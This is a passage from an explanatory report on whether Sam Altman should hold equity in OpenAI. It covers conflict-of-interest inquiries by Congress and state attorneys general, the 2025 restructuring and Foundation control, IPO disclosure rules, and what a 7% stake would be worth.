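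Whether recusal removes the conflict also depends on who decides in Altman's place. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two startups that Altman has backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026). If Brockman made the decision, part of the conflict would remain.

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had complained about disclosure. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says they were uneasy about how little they knew of his startup investments. After his return, a new board created an audit committee to review possible conflicts involving directors and officers. Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* says OpenAI never disclosed what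 the committee found. Altman may have disclosed everything to the current board, but outsiders cannot check.

### The requests from Congress and the attorneys general

On 8 May 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, sent Altman the letter about Brockman's holdings. Comer said he was investigating whether money from nonprofits was being used to inflate the value of companies in which the nonprofits' leaders had invested. He asked for a briefing from an OpenAI officer by 22 May, along with the company's conflict-of-interest policies and all documents about the audit committee. He did not ask Altman to testify in the letter, although some coverage said he had demanded it.

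Comer's most serious example came from press reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. At that price, a 31% holding would be worth more than $10 billion on paper, about as much as the OpenAI stake that Bloomberg had described in 2024. Helion's valuation in June was less than half the proposed $35 billion, although a large deal with OpenAI might have made Helion more valuable.

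Four days after Comer's letter, ten Republican state attorneys general (early reports counted six), led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They wanted the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely before the company sold shares to the public. They argued that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" because they own funds that would have to include OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

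Neither letter is a finding, and no outcome from either request has become public. Comer relied on news reports for his account of Altman's dealings, and the SEC declined to comment to Reuters. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that Altman has said OpenAI will not go public before 2027, so the filings that the attorneys general want the SEC to examine may take longer to appear. A US company going public must describe significant transactions with businesses in which its executives have a material interest, so the prospectus should reveal more about these deals than OpenAI has so far.

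### Altman's regret

Altman now thinks refusing equity was a mistake. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he said it was a "big trust-destroying thing to not have equity" in an interview that Vanity Fair recorded in September 2026 and published in October. He said that most people do not think about money that way and that he wished he had just taken the stock. When asked whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true", and then spoke of having interesting work and leaving a mark.

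In 2023 Altman presented his lack of equity as a sign that he did the job for love. In 2026 he complained that people found this hard to believe and looked for another motive. Public distrust of this kind is a reason to give him a stake, but it does not answer the worry that shares would affect his decisions. In the same interview, he said that OpenAI would put its mission first even if its share price fell "a lot". Such a fall would cost him little while his only interest in OpenAI is the small one he has through Y Combinator.

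If Altman had taken equity in 2019, when employees first received it, the stake would have been easier to defend than a grant in 2024. OpenAI's rules allowed it, and it would not have been part of a restructuring he was helping to design. But he would have entered the restructuring talks as an owner who stood to gain from lifting the profit cap, and the 2019 rule would have barred him from voting on it.

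## What the 2025 restructuring decided about Altman's stake

The plan Reuters described in September 2024 would have ended the nonprofit's control of OpenAI and given Altman shares for the first time. The 2025 restructuring did neither. OpenAI explained in detail why the nonprofit would stay in control, but not why Altman received no shares.

### The plans of 2024 and 2025

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, two weeks after the Reuters report. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), state law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, examined the plan alongside her.

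On 27 December, OpenAI (2024) published the board's aims. A public benefit corporation with ordinary shares would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

On 5 May 2025, the board gave up the plan to end nonprofit control. OpenAI (2025) attributed the change to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". This is weak evidence that anyone planned a grant for him, because although "everyone" literally includes him, he was contrasting ordinary stock with the capped-profit arrangement.

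Ten days later, the company's lawyers defended the new plan to Bonta in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because OpenAI could not offer them traditional equity, and that those who did invest had made their funding conditional on changes to the structure. They also said employees' shares were necessary to attract talent. They did not mention equity for Altman, although he and Sarah Friar had told staff in 2024 that investors were concerned about his having none. Investors eventually got their ordinary shares without a grant to Altman, so if they ever asked for one, they did not insist on it.

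The nonprofit's proposed stake also grew. Press reports in January 2025 put it at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calculated as between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. In September, Taylor said in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that it would exceed $100 billion. Altman had no shares that the increase could dilute.

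### Ownership and control since October 2025

The table shows who owned OpenAI Group PBC when the restructuring closed, using OpenAI's percentages. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion.

| Owner | Share at closing | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion |
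| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

All of them hold the same type of stock, with no cap on returns. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain complained in November 2025 that OpenAI had not disclosed enough to value the warrant. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the Foundation's rights to shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, on top of $140.2 billion in equity.

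The Foundation's control does not depend on the size of its stake. Its special Class N shares give its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can also dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, but they cannot remove more than a third of the board this way in any twelve months. If every share counts equally and the Foundation votes its 26% against a dismissal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it.

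Altman sits on the Foundation's board with seven directors whom OpenAI classes as independent. At closing, all the Foundation's directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, were also to serve on the company's board. Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors would be "effectively meaningless" if people on both boards were loyal mainly to the company. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was already "illusory". Through his Foundation seat, Altman has one of eight votes in choosing the people who would decide whether to give him shares.

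### The announcement that Altman would get no stake

The most direct evidence that Altman would not get a stake is a one-sentence Reuters report from the day the restructuring closed. *OpenAI says CEO Altman will not get a stake* (Sophia, 2025) attributed the news to OpenAI and gave no reason. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced the completed restructuring the same day without mentioning Altman's equity. OpenAI's published ownership figures alone do not show whether Altman held shares, because any he held would be included in the 47% that belongs to employees and investors.

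The Foundation's board unanimously approved restructuring terms that gave Altman no equity, but this does not establish that the directors had decided he should receive none. Taylor had confirmed in 2024 that the board was discussing equity for Altman. No public document records how those discussions ended. The directors may have rejected a grant or postponed it, or Altman may have turned one down.

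Altman later regretted not taking the stock, which suggests that he had some choice, but he may have been thinking of 2019, when employees first received shares, rather than 2025.

### The attorneys general's conditions

Neither state is known to have required that Altman receive no shares. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed the day before closing, does not name Altman, and none of its 28 numbered paragraphs deals with executives' equity. One paragraph provides that the memorandum contains all the agreed terms and that no other understandings, "oral or otherwise", are binding. That rules out an enforceable side agreement between California and OpenAI about his shares.

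Bonta relied on nonpublic information from OpenAI, and his agreement not to object depended on that information being accurate and omitting no material facts. If OpenAI told his office that Altman would receive nothing, a grant soon afterwards could have raised questions about whether it had fully disclosed its plans. There is no public evidence that OpenAI gave such an assurance.

Jennings' office lists eight commitments in its announcement, and none concerns executives' pay or shares. Not For Private Gain, which analysed both states' terms, also reports no condition on Altman's equity. The group had asked earlier in 2025 whether directors would receive shares, so it had reason to look for such a condition.

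The conditions address conflicts of interest by requiring most of the company's directors to be independent, which excludes employees and managers. Altman therefore cannot serve on the compensation committee. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each.

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If Altman received shares, this rule would forbid him, as a director, from weighing their value when the board voted on whether to release a risky model. It would help less with conflicts of interest in his daily running of the company. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and the mission may diverge, such as lobbying. The rule also cannot guarantee that a large personal stake has no influence on a director.

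### Whether OpenAI could still give him shares

Nothing in California's memorandum or Delaware's published summary bars a later grant of equity to Altman. The memorandum lists the company decisions that need the Foundation's written approval, such as selling the business or changing its mission. Share awards to executives are not on the list, although the Foundation must approve some new shares that carry a vote in electing directors. OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to certain changes, including a change of control, but an ordinary award to Altman would not require notice.

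The new rules also weaken Altman's original reason for refusing equity, which was to help keep a disinterested majority on the board. He already counts as a non-independent director because he is an employee, so accepting shares would not change the number of independent directors.

The compensation committee would still have to justify the award, and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies would apply. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict those policies are. Business Today (2026) reports that OpenAI never published the details of the safeguards it introduced after Altman's return in 2023.

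The company's new legal form may also make the federal tax on excessive benefits to charity insiders more relevant. The tax applies to benefits paid through a corporation if the charity owns more than half of the stock by value or votes. The Foundation owns far less than half by value, but it alone elects the directors. If the tax authorities treated that as a majority of the votes, Altman would risk a heavy tax on any part of a grant that exceeded the value of his work.

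### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

The jury that sided with Altman in May 2026 considered Musk's claims about OpenAI's charitable purpose, not whether Altman should own part of the company. OpenAI had given him no shares, and a future grant would raise separate questions about its size and who approved it.

### The planned share listing

No equity grant to Altman, proposed or completed, had become public by early December 2026. According to Dina, Altman confirmed in his September 2026 interview with Vanity Fair that he still had no direct equity, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through Y Combinator. OpenAI's employees, meanwhile, receive unusually large stock awards. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) describes that average as the highest for any technology startup in history. For about 4,000 employees, it amounts to roughly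 $6 billion.

A public listing would make any change to Altman's stake easier to see. Garfinkle reports that Altman attributed the listing's delay beyond 2026 to safety, telling Fortune in September that this was "an ill-advised moment to go public". He told Vanity Fair the same month that OpenAI was in no rush.

US companies can submit a draft prospectus to the SEC confidentially, but they must publish it at least 15 days before they begin marketing the shares. The prospectus must state the chief executive's pay for the last full financial year, including any share awards and their estimated value, and list the shares that each director and senior executive owns. A grant made just before the listing would therefore be hard to hide, even if Altman had to wait years for the shares to vest.

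The ownership table might still leave out his Y Combinator interest. The SEC counts people as owners if they can vote or sell the shares, or can acquire them within 60 days, which investors in a fund usually cannot. A prospectus could therefore list Altman as owning no OpenAI shares even though he stood to gain if their price rose. Musk's lawyers found the same omission in his Senate answer.

If OpenAI went public, Altman would have to report most changes in his holdings within two business days. The main US stock exchanges also require shareholders to approve most plans that pay executives in shares. OpenAI's other owners would then have a say in the terms of any stake he received. In 2024, outsiders saw no sign that they had one.

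### What 7% would be worth now

A 7% stake would have been worth $35 billion at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, and $59.6 billion at its spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion. The latter is nearly six times the $10.5 billion given in the original reports.

If Altman had received 7% in 2024, he would probably own a smaller percentage today, because OpenAI has since raised money from investors and paid employees in stock. $59.6 billion is therefore an upper limit on what the stake would be worth at this valuation. Storyboard18's *OpenAI sets aside 10% equity pool for employees as valuation talks accelerate* (2026) cites a report that the company had reserved stock equal to 10% of itself for staff. If all of that were new shares issued after Altman's grant, his 7% would have shrunk to 6.3%, worth about $53.7 billion. Shares sold to new investors would have reduced his percentage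 further.

A new grant of 7% would avoid that past dilution, but it would dilute existing owners. If the Foundation still held 26% and OpenAI issued new shares to Altman, the Foundation's stake would fall to about 24.2%. At a valuation of $852 billion, it would lose about $15.5 billion on paper, more than the entire stake Bloomberg described in 2024 was worth at the time.
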